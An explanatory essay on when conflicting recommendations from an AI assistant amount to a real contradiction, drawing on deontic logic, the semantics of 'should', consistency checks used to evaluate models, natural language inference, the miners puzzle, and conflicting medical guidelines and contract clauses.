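# Conflicting recommendations and value judgments in AI outputs, and when they contradict each other

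## Contradiction, conflict and what a consistency check assumes

An AI assistant can give different advice about the same decision on different days. Suppose a user describes a job offer on Monday and the assistant replies, "You should take the new job." On Thursday the user describes the same offer in a new session, and the assistant replies, "You should stay where you are." The user cannot do both, so many people would call this a contradiction, and a program that looks for inconsistent outputs might well flag it as one.

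Work in several fields bears on whether conflicting outputs contradict each other. Logicians study which claims about obligation can be true together. Moral philosophers have argued for some sixty years over whether a person can have two obligations and be able to meet only one. AI researchers build consistency checkers, which are people, programs or models that compare several outputs of an AI system and flag those that are inconsistent. They have mostly tested these checkers on outputs such as forecasts, which eventually prove true or false. Advice is harder to check because two recommendations can conflict without the system having made a mistake, whereas a contradiction means that at least one output is false.

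### Contradiction, contraries and practical conflict

In the strict sense, two claims contradict each other when one of them must be true and the other false. *Contradiction* (2006), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of "She is sitting" and "She is not sitting". Contraries cannot both be true either, but they can both be false. For example, a dog cannot be black all over and white all over, but it can be brown. Everyday speech and many checkers use "contradiction" for both. The difference matters only when someone has to act on the verdict, because learning that one of two contradictory claims is false shows that the other is true, while learning that one of two contraries is false leaves open whether the other is true.

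A practical conflict differs from a contradiction. It holds between two recommendations, commands or obligations when nobody can carry out both. "Be in Leeds at noon" and "Be in Lyon at noon" conflict in this way if they apply to the same day, and we can see this without asking whether either is true.

The job pair is a practical conflict but not strictly a contradiction, because both replies could be false. Perhaps the user should go back to university instead, or perhaps either job would do and it is false that the user should pick one over the other. Whether the two replies are at least contraries depends on more than their wording.

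### Five pairs

Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, has a shorthand for normative claims about what someone should, must or may do. (Claims about what is good or bad are also normative, but they need other tools.) OA means "it is obligatory that A", PA means "it is permitted that A", and ¬ means "not". *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual equivalences: ¬OA is equivalent to P¬A (no obligation to do A means permission not to do it), and ¬PA is equivalent to O¬A. The position of ¬ matters because ¬OA means only that A is not obligatory, while O¬A means that A is forbidden.

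| Pair | In symbols | What meaning alone settles | What needs a further premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| You should take the job / It is not the case that you should take the job | OA, ¬OA | Contradiction | Nothing, if "should" has the same sense in both |
| You should take the job / You should refrain from taking it | OA, O¬A | Practical conflict; both claims can be false | That they cannot both be true, which would make them contraries |
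| You should take the job / You may refrain from taking it | OA, P¬A | Contradiction, if "may refrain" means "no obligation to take" | That "should" and "may" are equally strict |
| You may take the job / You may refrain from taking it | PA, P¬A | No conflict; both can be true | That at least one of them is true |
| You should take the new job / You should stay where you are | OA, OB | Neither contradiction nor conflict | That you can do only one (for a practical conflict); principles about obligation as well (for contraries) |

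The pair that misleads people most is "should take" (OA) and "should refrain" (O¬A), because the two look contradictory. The contradictory of OA is ¬OA, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* points out, and O¬A entails ¬OA only with the axiom that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden. Most people find the axiom obvious, and the encyclopedia's entry on contradiction assumes something like it when it classes "A priest must marry" and "A priest can't marry" as contraries. But it is still a premise, and someone who believes in real moral dilemmas may reject it. The same axiom is needed to show that the two permissions can't both be false, since if they were, taking the job and refraining from it would both be forbidden.

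"You should take the job, but you may turn it down" is good English, but replacing "should" with "must" makes the sentence unacceptable. Silk classes "should" and "ought" as weak necessity modals and "must" and "have to" as strong ones. The "may" in ordinary advice seems to deny only strong necessity, meaning that nobody is forcing you. Writing the "should" of advice as O is therefore an idealisation, and a checker that relies on it will wrongly report a contradiction in politely worded advice.

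The replies about the job belong in the bottom row of the table. Staying in the current job is not the same as refraining from taking the new one, since the user could also refrain by resigning to go travelling. Staying and taking the new job are incompatible only because of facts about the two jobs, such as their hours, their cities or an exclusivity clause. A user who could do both part-time would face no conflict. Even when the jobs are incompatible, the meanings of OA and OB allow both to be true, and only further principles about obligation rule that out.

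A language model used as the checker may itself get these relations wrong. "It is obligatory to answer, so it is permitted to answer" and "it is not permitted to answer, so it is not obligatory" are contrapositives, and anyone who accepts either should accept both. Ozeki and colleagues found that even the best models they tested in 2025 often treated the two differently.

### Where the "not" goes in "you shouldn't"

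It is hard to say in English that A is not obligatory (¬OA). The obvious way to deny "You should take the job" is "You shouldn't take the job", which normally means that not taking it is obligatory (O¬A). Rabern and Todd (2023), in *A puzzle about scope for restricted deontic modals*, contrast "She doesn't have to leave", which denies an obligation, with "She oughtn't to leave", which asserts an obligation to refrain. Iatridou and Zeijlstra classify "must", "ought" and "should" as verbs that take scope over negation, and "have to" and "need to" as verbs that fall under it.

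Homer (2015), in *Neg-raising and positive polarity*, tests the meaning of "shouldn't" by adding a permission. "John shouldn't jog, it is okay if he does" sounds self-defeating, which it would not if "shouldn't" merely lifted an obligation. Homer explains plain "shouldn't" by placing "should" among the words that, like "some", resist being interpreted under a negation in their own clause. Speakers therefore interpret "should" as if it stood above the "not", so "John shouldn't jog" means that he should refrain from jogging.

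A different mechanism can produce the same effect when the negation is in a higher clause, as in "I don't think that John should marry Susan". The hearer takes the sentence to deny that John should marry her, takes for granted that either he should or he should refrain, and concludes that he should refrain. That conclusion does not follow from "I don't think that John has to marry Susan", which leaves him free to marry her or not.

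This matters for AI outputs because assistants produce sentences like "I don't think you should take the job" when they hedge, and such a sentence is usually read as advice against the job. That reading assumes that the user either should take the job or should refrain, which is false exactly when either choice is acceptable.

One exception, suggested by one of Homer's reviewers, is that "No, he shouldn't", in reply to "John should jog", can be a bare denial. Homer allows that the speaker may be objecting to what the other person said without recommending anything. So "he shouldn't" can mean O¬A in advice and something closer to ¬OA in a rebuttal, and a checker that reads sentences out of context cannot distinguish the two.

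### Why overseers compare outputs

Nobody can look up whether the user should take the job. Waiting gives only part of the answer, because a user who moves never sees how staying would have gone. Other outputs also cannot be checked against a known answer, for different reasons. A forecast for 2040 has no answer yet. A court that jails a suspect will not find out whether the suspect would have reoffended if released. No human can correct the evaluations of a chess engine that beats every human.

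Comparing outputs gets around this because it asks less of the overseer. One need not know the right answer to either question, only how the right answers must be related. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned the idea into a general framework. Take a model f and some inputs x₁, x₂ and so on. Suppose that the inputs stand in a relation P (no connection with the P of permission), and that whenever inputs stand in P, the true answers to them stand in a relation Q. Then a consistent model satisfies

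P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …).

If the inputs satisfy P and the model's answers violate Q, at least one answer is wrong, because the correct answers to those inputs would satisfy Q. The overseer does not learn which answer is wrong, and a model that passes the check may still be wrong about everything.

For example, a forecaster that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, whether or not the first number is accurate. In chess, two positions that are mirror images should get equal evaluations. Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays far above human level, nearly always passed this check, but on a few boards a rotation or reflection shifted its estimate of the winning chances by as much as 69%. One check on forecasts compared the probability of an event with the probability of its negation, which should add up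 to 1. The sum was off by more than 0.2 on 10.9% of the pairs for GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, and on 52.6% for the older GPT-3.5-turbo.

That negation check can easily mislead when applied to "should". Suppose an assistant assigns a probability of 0.3 to "the user should take the job" and 0.3 to "the user should refrain from taking it". These are consistent even though they sum to 0.6, because the remaining 0.4 can go to "either is fine". The probabilities must sum to 1 only when the second question is whether it is *not the case* that the user should take the job, and hardly anyone phrases a question that way.

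### What is left of the inference for advice

Fluri and colleagues state that the argument assumes a ground truth that is "unknown (but it exists)". This assumption is safe for chess, since a position has some value under perfect play whether or not anyone can compute it, and it is also safe for dated events. It is less safe for their third application, legal judgments (including bail decisions), where they note that people may disagree about the right decision.

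Suppose first that there is a truth about what the user should do. Then at least one reply is false if two conditions hold. Both replies must answer the same question, about the same options in the same circumstances, and "should take" and "should stay" must never both be true. The second condition is the Q of this case, and it needs the extra premises from the bottom row of the table. Both replies may be false. If the two jobs are about equally good, the assistant was wrong to say "should" on both Monday and Thursday, and an overseer who assumed that only one answer was bad would be mistaken.

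If there is no such truth, the proof fails, because it needed the step "had every answer been right, the answers would have been the true answers", and there are no true answers. But under any standard that picks a single winner, such as the user's income over the next five years, the two replies still cannot both be right. So if the facts were the same in both sessions, the assistant did not apply any such standard correctly both times. This is a finding about how the advice was produced, and a user might reasonably care about it, but it does not show that anything the assistant wrote was false.

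*Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) describes a scanner for tasks that have no single right answer. It checks only whether a model's answer follows from the reasoning before it, and doesn't penalize the model for hedging or for trying several directions before settling on one. Both replies about the job could pass if Monday's reasoning focused on salary, Thursday's focused on the user's children, and each recommendation followed from its own reasoning.

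Consistency may be a sign of good advice even where it proves nothing, and there is evidence that it is a sign of good forecasts. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) scored forecasters by the risk-free profit a trader could make by betting against their inconsistent probabilities, then compared those scores with accuracy once the events had resolved. More consistent forecasters were more accurate. The correlation was above 0.9 on some checks, though others were of little use for predicting accuracy. Adjusting a forecaster's answers to pass certain checks did not improve its accuracy or its consistency on the checks left out of the adjustment.

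I would not rely on this correlation to judge advice. It exists because predictions can be scored once events resolve, and there is no such score for advice like "You should take the new job".

 Where researchers have applied consistency to value judgments, they have had to put something in the place of the truth. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, trained models on labels that the models had generated themselves. Their method searches for the set of labels D that maximises

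U(D) = α · 𝒫(D) − ℐ(D),

where 𝒫 measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, ℐ counts the pairs of labels that are logically inconsistent, and α sets the balance between them. One task was to judge which of two responses is more helpful and harmless, under the rule that "A is better than B" contradicts "B is better than A". (Strictly these are contraries, since the responses may be equally good.) Training on the resulting labels beat training on crowdsourced human ones. But "beat" here means closer agreement with the majority vote of four people, so human opinion played the part of ground truth.

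The same researchers designed a task on which the method had to fail. They defined the better of two poems as the one containing the word "sun", but told the model only to pick the better poem. The model did no better than chance. A set of judgments can be perfectly consistent and still reflect a standard that is not the user's, which is a problem for anyone who wants to vet career advice by its coherence.

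### The labels of natural language inference

Many checkers give two sentences to a model trained on natural language inference, instead of spelling out P and Q for each case. Natural language inference is the task of deciding how one sentence (the hypothesis) relates to another (the premise). It has three labels: entailment if the hypothesis must be true when the premise is true, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral if it could be either.

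Much of this practice goes back to *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015), which presented about 570,000 sentence pairs. Workers read a photo's caption and wrote three more, one definitely true of the photo, one possibly true and one definitely false. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, "The pets are sitting on a couch" is definitely false. The two captions are contraries, since both would be false if the dogs were asleep in a kennel. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025) defines contradiction just as broadly, as a pair of sentences that are not both true in any possible world, so labeling a pair a contradiction doesn't imply that either sentence is true.

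Other definitions are looser still. In *Finding Contradictions in Text*, de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning (2008) considered the strict standard but chose a working definition under which two sentences contradict each other if they are extremely unlikely to be true together. "Sally sold a boat to John" and "John sold a boat to Sally" are contradictory under this definition, although each might have sold the other a boat. Both standards remain in use. The annotation guidelines in *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026) require that the hypothesis "must be false", while *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) prompts a model judge to decide only whether it is "most likely false".

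Whether the job pair counts as a contradiction can depend on the wording of the definition. Someone who accepts that the user should take the new job will probably think it false that the user should stay, which is enough if the definition says "most likely false". If it says "must be false", the pair counts only once the extra premises are added.

Whether two sentences contradict each other also depends on whether they describe the same event. Bowman and colleagues give the example of a report that a boat sank in the Pacific and a report that a boat sank in the Atlantic. The reports contradict each other if they describe one sinking, and are neutral if they describe two. Photo captions largely avoid this problem because both sentences describe the same scene. Two chat sessions have no shared photo, so a checker that labels them has to assume that the decision discussed on Monday is the same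 one discussed on Thursday.

Captions are also poor training data for handling advice because they describe what is the case, in the present tense. *Detecting Logical Relation In Contract Clauses* (2021) identifies this as a substantial limitation for finding conflicts between contract clauses, which are full of modal verbs. Some systems drop the modal verb altogether. The one in *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026) translates each sentence into a graph with 28 kinds of relation, none of which can place a whole proposition under an operator such as "may". Without such an operator, a system cannot record whether a sentence requires the user to take the job or merely permits it, and most of the distinctions in the table of five pairs are lost.

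A model that gets the logic right can still be of little use to an overseer. *A Straightforward Pipeline for Targeted Entailment and Contradiction Detection* (2025) runs an off-the-shelf inference model over pairs of sentences, keeps those labelled entailment or contradiction, and discards those labelled neutral. Under the strict definition of contradiction, and without further premises, "You should take the new job" and "You should stay where you are" are correctly labelled neutral. The pipeline would therefore discard the pair, even though the user cannot follow both recommendations.

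## Recommendations that answer different questions

Two recommendations contradict each other only if they answer the same question, and a reader usually can't tell from the words "you should do A" what the question was. Suppose a user asked on Monday which job would pay more over five years, and on Thursday which would leave more time for the children. The replies "You should take the new job" and "You should stay where you are" may both be true. The user still cannot follow both, so the practical conflict remains, but an overseer who looks for a false reply may not find one.

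### What "you should" leaves open

Advice of this form is incomplete until we know who it is for, what goal it serves, which standard it applies, what information it is based on, when the person should act, and what options they have. The two outputs in each row below differ mainly in one of these respects.

| What differs | One output | Another output |
|---|---|---|
| Who | To a house buyer: "You should get the price below £300,000." | To the seller: "You should get at least £300,000." |
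| Goal | To get home in time: "You should take a taxi." | To save money: "You should take the bus." |
| Standard | By the hospital's visiting rules: "You should leave at six." | By the duties of friendship: "You should stay past six." |
| Information | From the job advert: "You should accept." | From the advert and the employer's accounts: "You should turn it down." |
| Time | At noon: "You should take two painkillers." | At one o'clock: "You shouldn't take any painkillers." |
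| Options | Car or plane: "You should drive." | Car, plane or train: "You should take the train." |

The assistant in the first row may have served both clients well. Only one of them can succeed, but the two statements don't contradict each other, because "you" refers to a different person in each conversation. Someone might reasonably object to one assistant advising both sides of a sale, but for divided loyalty rather than inconsistency.

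Goals and standards are easy to confuse. A goal is something the user wants and can give up. For example, a user who stops caring about getting home in time no longer needs a taxi. A standard, such as a hospital's visiting hours, applies to people whether they care about it or not.

*Metaethical Contextualism Defended* (Björnsson and Finlay, 2010) quotes the philosopher Frank Jackson's example of recommendations that consider different options. One speaker says that Lucretia, a poisoner, ought to have used less painful poisons. The other replies that she ought to have used painless ones, and the first then replies that she ought to have used political means instead of poison. Each reply seems fair. According to Jackson, each one changes the set of alternatives under discussion, so neither speaker was necessarily wrong about the alternatives they had in mind.

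### How context completes the sentence

The linguist Angelika Kratzer gave the most influential account of how context does this. In *What 'must' and 'can' must and can mean* (1977), she argued that both words are relative to a body of premises. Roughly, something must happen if it follows from the premises, and it can happen if it is compatible with them. The same word can therefore express different things when the premises differ. *Modality and Language* (von Fintel 2006) gives several examples with "have to". In "Visitors have to leave by six pm", the premises are a hospital's regulations. In "I have to sneeze", they concern the state of the speaker's nose. In "To get home in time, you have to take a taxi", they include a goal.

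Kratzer's later version has two ingredients. The modal base B is a set of possible worlds, meaning complete ways things could be, that are open given the circumstances or the evidence. The ordering source g ranks those worlds by a law, a goal or someone's desires. Then

"It must be that A" is true ⟺ A holds in every world in Best(B, g),

where Best(B, g) contains the top-ranked worlds of B. For "may", A has to hold in only some of them.

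Von Fintel uses a parking fine to show why one ingredient is not enough. A city fines anyone who double-parks. Robin has double-parked, so "Robin must pay a fine" seems true. But in worlds where everyone obeys the bylaws, nobody double-parks, so nobody pays a fine for it. If we considered only those worlds, the sentence would be false. Kratzer's modal base contains only worlds where Robin has already double-parked. She then ranks those worlds by how closely they follow the bylaws, and Robin pays in all the best ones, so the sentence is true.

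Most of the table fits into this scheme. Information, time and options affect which worlds are in B, while goals and standards determine g. The formula also shows when the two job replies compete. If B and g are the same for both, the replies can be true together only if the user takes the new job and stays in the old one in every top-ranked world, which is impossible when the jobs exclude each other. With everything held fixed, then, the replies are contraries. (The formula gets this result by assuming that there are some top-ranked worlds and that they meet every requirement, which believers in moral dilemmas would dispute.)

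A speaker can state the premises with a phrase like "according to the hospital regulations". Otherwise, von Fintel notes, listeners rely on contextual clues and on reasoning about what the speaker intends. When the speaker is an AI assistant, most of those clues are in the user's prompt and the earlier conversation. A checker that receives only the two replies lacks those clues, so it cannot tell whether B and g stayed the same.

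This account could excuse too much, since we can invent a pair of goals to reconcile any two conflicting replies. Suppose the user asked only "Should I take the job?" in both sessions, and the assistant weighed salary on Monday and family on Thursday. The two goals explain the conflict but don't justify it, because the user wanted to know what to do all things considered and got answers to two narrower questions without being told so. Different goals justify conflicting recommendations only if they came from what the user asked or the information the user supplied.

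### Ten miners and two shafts

Information is the most contested of the six, and much of the debate concerns a puzzle that Kolodny and MacFarlane (2010) discuss in *Ifs and Oughts*. Ten miners are together in either shaft A or shaft B, and the rescuers do not know which. Floodwater is coming, and the rescuers have enough sandbags to block only one shaft. Blocking a shaft sends all the water into the other one and drowns anyone there. If the rescuers block neither, both shafts fill halfway and only the lowest miner drowns.

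| Action | Saved if miners are in A | Saved if miners are in B | Expected number saved at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block shaft B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

An adviser who does not know which shaft the miners are in should recommend blocking neither, while one who knows they are in A should recommend blocking A. Even a small difference in evidence can reverse the advice. If the probability that the miners are in A is p, blocking A saves 10p of them on average, which is more than the nine who are certain to be saved by blocking neither only when p is above 0.9. So if two advisers both want to save as many miners as they can, but one is 85% sure the miners are in A and the other is 95% sure, they will give conflicting advice although neither has made a mistake.

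The puzzle is a hard case for what Kolodny and MacFarlane call objectivism, the view that people ought to do whatever is best given all the facts. On this view, the uninformed adviser is simply wrong. But the rescuers already know that blocking neither shaft is not the best action given all the facts, because blocking the right one would save all ten. G. E. Moore defended objectivism by saying that people may assert what is probably true even if they do not know it. That defence fails here because there is no chance that blocking neither is best. Kolodny and MacFarlane doubt the defence even when the probability is high. A driver at a blind junction on a country road ought to slow down, even though there is very probably no car coming and speeding through is therefore very probably the best action given all the facts.

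On the opposite view, subjectivism, what someone ought to do depends only on what they know. This gives the right answer for the rescuers but wrongly implies that good advice can be false. An adviser who knows that the miners are in A will tell the rescuers, "You ought to block shaft A." On this view, that statement is false when the adviser makes it, because the rescuers' own information favours blocking neither shaft.

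It is also not enough to distinguish one objective and one subjective sense of "ought". Kolodny and MacFarlane describe an adviser who does not know where the miners are but understands the water better than the rescuers do. This adviser can see that blocking A will lose one miner whichever shaft they are in, while each of the other two actions will save all ten or none. The right advice is to block A, which is the best action given what the adviser knows, but not given all the facts or what the rescuers know. We could go on describing advisers with different information indefinitely.

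The puzzle also has a version that a single speaker can produce. A rescuer may accept all of these at once:

1. We ought to block neither shaft.
2. If the miners are in A, we ought to block A.
3. If the miners are in B, we ought to block B.
4. The miners are in A or in B.

By ordinary logic, the last three imply that we ought to block A or we ought to block B, which is incompatible with the first. Kolodny and MacFarlane keep all four statements and reject the inference. On their account, we evaluate a conditional beginning "if the miners are in A" by adding that location to what we know and then judging what we ought to do. We judge the conclusion without that addition, so it does not follow, even if the miners are in fact in A. They therefore give up modus ponens (from "if P then Q" and P, infer Q) as a universally valid rule for everyday conditionals. The rule remains safe when P is already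 known, and in most cases where the truth of Q does not depend on what anyone knows. Contextualists have other solutions. Dowell, in *Contextualist Solutions to Three Puzzles about Practical Conditionals*, argues that one of them handles such conditionals better.

Assistants often give advice like "You should take the job, but if the firm is about to fail, you should turn it down." A checker that translated each "should" into a simple symbol and applied ordinary logic could conclude that the firm is not about to fail. If an assistant wrote in another output that the firm is about to fail, the checker would flag a contradiction, even though the advice may have been sound for someone who did not know this.

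### Whether the better-informed adviser disagrees

Contextualists hold that speakers can use the same "ought" sentence to make different claims, because context determines which information and which standard are relevant. The obvious objection is that the rescuers and the adviser who knows where the miners are would then not disagree. The rescuers claim that blocking neither shaft is best given what they know, the adviser claims that blocking A is best given what the adviser knows, and both are right. Kolodny and MacFarlane compare this with a speaker in Miami who says "It is warm here" and a speaker in Anchorage who replies "No, it isn't warm here." The reply from Anchorage is absurd, but the adviser can naturally tell the rescuers, "No, you ought to block shaft A."

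A contextualist can answer that "ought" is relative to the combined information of everyone in the conversation. Given what the rescuers and the adviser know between them, the rescuers' claim was then false and the adviser was right to correct it. Kolodny and MacFarlane respond with an adviser whom nobody expected, a physicist running an experiment in a neighbouring shaft who has heard sounds coming from A. If "ought" depends on the information of anyone who might turn up, the rescuers never had good grounds for saying that they ought to block neither shaft. If it does not, contextualism still does not explain the physicist's "No".

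Björnsson and Finlay think that contextualists can accept either answer. Perhaps the rescuers were asking what would be best given all the information they could get before they had to act. In that case, the physicist's news makes their claim false, though it was reasonable. Oddly, this means their claim would have been true if the physicist had kept quiet.

Their main reply is that the rescuers care about saving miners, and care about the truth of "ought" claims only as a means to that. They support it with a version of the case in which the physicist's data are hard to interpret. With the data, a rescuer has a 99% chance of correctly judging that blocking A is best and a 1% chance of wrongly blocking neither. Without the data, the rescuer is certain to judge correctly that blocking neither is best on the information available. Sharing the data therefore makes a wrong judgment more likely,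 but the physicist should clearly share them, because doing so raises the expected number of survivors from 9 to 9.99.

Björnsson and Finlay explain the physicist's "No" by pointing out that "yes" and "no" often respond to something other than what the speaker strictly asserted. If someone says "I was told that Sally stole the money", the natural reply is "Yes, that's true, she did", which is about Sally, not about what the speaker was told. Similarly, they argue, the physicist is rejecting the rescuers' decision, or the claim that their sentence would express now that better information has arrived. They also think the physicist would more naturally say "No, don't do that!" than "No, that's false!"

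Kolodny and MacFarlane prefer relativism, the view that both speakers are talking about a single claim whose truth depends on who is assessing it. On this view, a sentence used in context c₁ is true as assessed from context c₂ if it is true given the facts of c₁ and the information relevant in c₂. "You ought to block neither" is therefore true as the rescuers assess it and false as the physicist assesses it, and the physicist who answers "No" is denying the same claim the rescuers made.

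This is a simpler explanation of the "No", but it doesn't easily account for what people say afterwards. Suppose the rescuers block neither shaft, save nine miners, and then learn that all ten were in A. At the debriefing it seems right to say they did what they ought to have done, although on the information everyone now has, blocking A was better. Relativists can answer that people at a debriefing choose to judge by the information the rescuers had at the time. But then relativists need conversational rules about as complicated as the contextualist's, and Björnsson and Finlay suspect a stalemate between the two views.

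Philosophers remain divided. McKenna (2014), in *Disagreeing about 'ought'*, argues that Björnsson and Finlay succeed in explaining advice but not in explaining how people report disagreement. Bronfman and Dowell (2014), in *The Language of Reasons and Ought*, defend a theory in Kratzer's style against relativism and other rivals. Finlay (2017), in *Disagreement Lost and Found*, concedes that philosophers who were not already sympathetic have generally found it implausible to locate disagreement anywhere but in what the speakers assert. (Whether moral standards vary in the same way as information is a further dispute, about value judgments.)

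For AI outputs, the choice between the two theories mainly affects which replies we call false. Suppose that on Monday the assistant saw only the job advert, and on Thursday it also saw the employer's accounts. A contextualist can say that both replies were true, while a relativist will say that anyone who has read the accounts should call Monday's reply false. Neither theory gives a reason to think that the assistant reasoned badly on Monday, and under both the user should act on Thursday's advice. If the assistant writes "I was wrong earlier" after seeing the accounts, that is therefore weak evidence of an earlier error, because people say the same thing when new information changes their advice.

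### Guidelines that only some people can follow together

Medical guidelines are more explicit than ordinary advice, since they usually specify the patients and the treatment. Even so, organisations publish differing recommendations for the same patients. Zadrozny, Hematialam and Garbayo (2017), in *Towards Semantic Modeling of Contradictions and Disagreements*, proposed a way for a program to classify these differences. They call two guidelines contradictory if it is impossible to follow both, and say that two guidelines disagree if some patients can follow both and others cannot.

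To make this formal, they write a recommendation as p(a, o), where p is the thing recommended, a is a parameter such as a dose or a frequency, and o is the organisation that issued it. The parameters of each kind form a lattice, a structure in which any two elements have a meet, written a₁ ∧ a₂. For guidelines, we can think of the meet as the least demanding requirement that guarantees both of the originals. The bottom element ⊥ stands for a requirement that nobody can satisfy. Then p(a₁, o₁) and p(a₂, o₂)

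- are contradictory if a₁ ∧ a₂ = ⊥;
- disagree if a₁ ∧ a₂ is not ⊥ but differs from a₁ or from a₂.

In an exercise example from Zadrozny and colleagues, one organisation recommends at least 150 minutes of activity a week and another recommends 150 to 300. The meet, or overlap, of the two recommendations is 150 to 300 minutes. This differs from the first recommendation but is not ⊥ (no overlap), so the guidelines disagree without contradicting each other. Someone who exercises for 30 minutes on six days a week does 180 minutes and satisfies both. In their mammography example, one organisation recommended a mammogram every year for women aged 50 to 74 at average risk of breast cancer, and another recommended one every two years. Zadrozny and colleagues set the meet of "annual" and "biennial" to ⊥, which makes these guidelines contradictory.

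Zadrozny and colleagues' prototype compared twelve recommendation sentences with the breast-screening guidelines of seven organisations. It made two false alarms and two misses in 84 comparisons, for an accuracy of 95%. This result is not evidence for the lattice method, because the prototype used a search engine to find similar sentences and then matched the recommendation and the age group. The step that turns text into formulas had not yet been built, so the program never computed a meet.

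The definitions also have problems. Two guidelines are "contradictory" here if nobody can follow both, but this is a practical conflict and doesn't imply that one is right and the other wrong. Both would be mistaken if a mammogram every three years were best, which it might be. And if we read p(a, o) as a report that organisation o recommends a, both reports are true.

The verdict on mammography also depends on how we read "every two years". If it means *exactly* every two years, no woman can follow both guidelines. If it means *at least* every two years, a woman who goes every year follows both, the meet is "annual", and the guidelines merely disagree. Whoever builds the lattice has to choose between these readings by hand, and the reason for the guideline would help them choose. An organisation probably means "exactly" if it chose two years partly to limit overdiagnosis, and "at least"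 if it chose two years as a minimum standard of care.

The exercise example fits the formula better than it fits the definition in words. Anyone who can manage 200 minutes a week can follow both recommendations, so it is hard to see which patients could not. Under the formula, "20 minutes or more" and "30 minutes or more" also disagree, although everyone who follows the second follows the first. In such cases, "disagree" may mean only that one guideline recommends more.

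Guidelines also change over time. Zadrozny and colleagues report that the US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel that issues national advice on screening, told clinicians to base the decision about mammograms for women aged 40 to 49 on each woman's risk and preferences. A woman of 45 who preferred yearly mammograms could follow both that advice and an organisation that recommended yearly screening. In 2024 the Task Force began recommending a mammogram every two years for women aged 40 to 74. If that means exactly every two years, she can no longer follow both. An assistant that reported the older advice in 2023 and the newer advice in 2025 was accurate both times.

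### Particular patients, contracts and changing instructions

A guideline for a typical patient leaves some details unspecified, and the details of an actual patient can create or remove a conflict. Čyras and Oliveira (2019), in *Resolving Conflicts in Clinical Guidelines using Argumentation*, consider patients who have two illnesses and so fall under two guidelines. One guideline recommends an NSAID, a type of anti-inflammatory drug, to reduce blood clotting. The other recommends against aspirin, which is an NSAID, because it increases gastrointestinal bleeding. For a patient who is already bleeding, there are arguments both for and against giving aspirin.

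Their system adds the patient's condition and goals, the patient's preferences among treatments and the clinician's priorities among goals. In their illustration, a clinician who has ibuprofen, another NSAID, can prescribe it instead. If aspirin is the only drug available and the patient insists on medication, the first recommendation takes priority. If the patient has no preference and the clinician cares more about bleeding than about clotting, the second takes priority. These additions supply several items in the table of six pairs, chiefly the person, the goal and the options. One weakness is the scale of strength, which runs from "must" at 1 through "may" at 0 to "must not" at −1. Any value of 0 or above counts as a recommendation to act, so "you may take aspirin" becomes mild advice to take it.

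Part of the difficulty with contracts is deciding what counts as a conflict. *Detecting Logical Relation In Contract Clauses* describes a small model, trained on photo captions, that compared real contract clauses with clauses people had written to conflict with them. In one pair, one clause set arbitration in Tampa, Florida, and the other in St. Petersburg, Florida. The model scored entailment at 0.92 and contradiction at 0.02. It did much better when the conflict was visible in the wording, scoring contradiction at 0.88 for cooperation in "no" and in "all" shipping procedures. As with the two jobs, only knowledge of the world shows that the two cities exclude each other.

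A better model would not fix the labels, even though current models know far more about the world than that one did. In one pair that the dataset counts as a conflict, one clause requires a company to supply a prototype by May 1 and the other by June 12. Delivery in April satisfies both, so the pair would count only as a disagreement under Zadrozny and colleagues' formula. In another pair, the purchaser "shall" be responsible for property taxes in one clause and "may" be in the other. The dataset labels this a conflict between an obligation and a permission. The model scored it 0.96 for entailment, which is right by the usual logic of obligation, because whatever is obligatory is also permitted. The clauses conflict only if "may" also implies that the purchaser is free not to pay.

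Sometimes the conflicting statements come from one person who has changed their mind. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) gives the example of Karli, who tells an AI agent, "Do not share my medical records." After she marries, she says the agent may tell her husband about her prescriptions. After she has children, she says it must share her health conditions with them. Olson and colleagues built an agent that time-stamps each instruction and checks whether the behaviour one instruction covers is a special case of the behaviour another covers.

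A later, narrower permission creates an exception to an earlier prohibition, so the husband may learn about the prescriptions but no one else may. A later, broader prohibition cancels an earlier permission. A narrow prohibition limits a broader permission regardless of which came first. If Karli has said nothing, the agent treats sensitive acts as forbidden, including sharing her records. Olson and colleagues designed these rules so that the agent can never conclude that the same act in the same situation is both allowed and forbidden. The agent uses instructions only to check whether an action it has already planned is allowed, so "you must share" allows it to tell the children but doesn't cause it to tell them.

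Letting later instructions override earlier ones makes sense for Karli, who has the authority to change her own rules. It is a poor way to choose between guidelines from two organisations, because the more recent one may rest on weaker evidence. The user also has no reason to prefer Thursday's advice about the job just because it came later, if the assistant had the same facts and the same question in both sessions.

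## Moral dilemmas and the premises that turn a conflict into a contradiction

Suppose, then, that the assistant had the same facts in both sessions and that the user asked both times what to do, all things considered. To conclude that "You should take the new job" and "You should stay where you are" cannot both be true, we must also assume that nobody ever ought to do two incompatible things, an assumption that a number of philosophers have argued against since the 1960s.

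### When a conflict is a dilemma

Jean-Paul Sartre described a student whose brother had died in the German offensive of 1940. The student wanted to join the Free French to avenge his brother and fight forces he regarded as evil, but his mother lived with him, and he was her one consolation in life. Staying would certainly help her, while leaving might help defeat an aggressor or might achieve nothing. He believed he had an obligation to do each, but he could not do both.

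Many moral conflicts can be resolved because one requirement overrides the other. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates considers someone who has borrowed a weapon from a friend who is no longer in his right mind. We should normally return what we borrow, but here preventing harm matters more, and the person can return the weapon once the friend recovers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore counts a conflict as a genuine moral dilemma only if the person ought to do each of two actions and can do either one but not both, and if neither requirement overrides the other.

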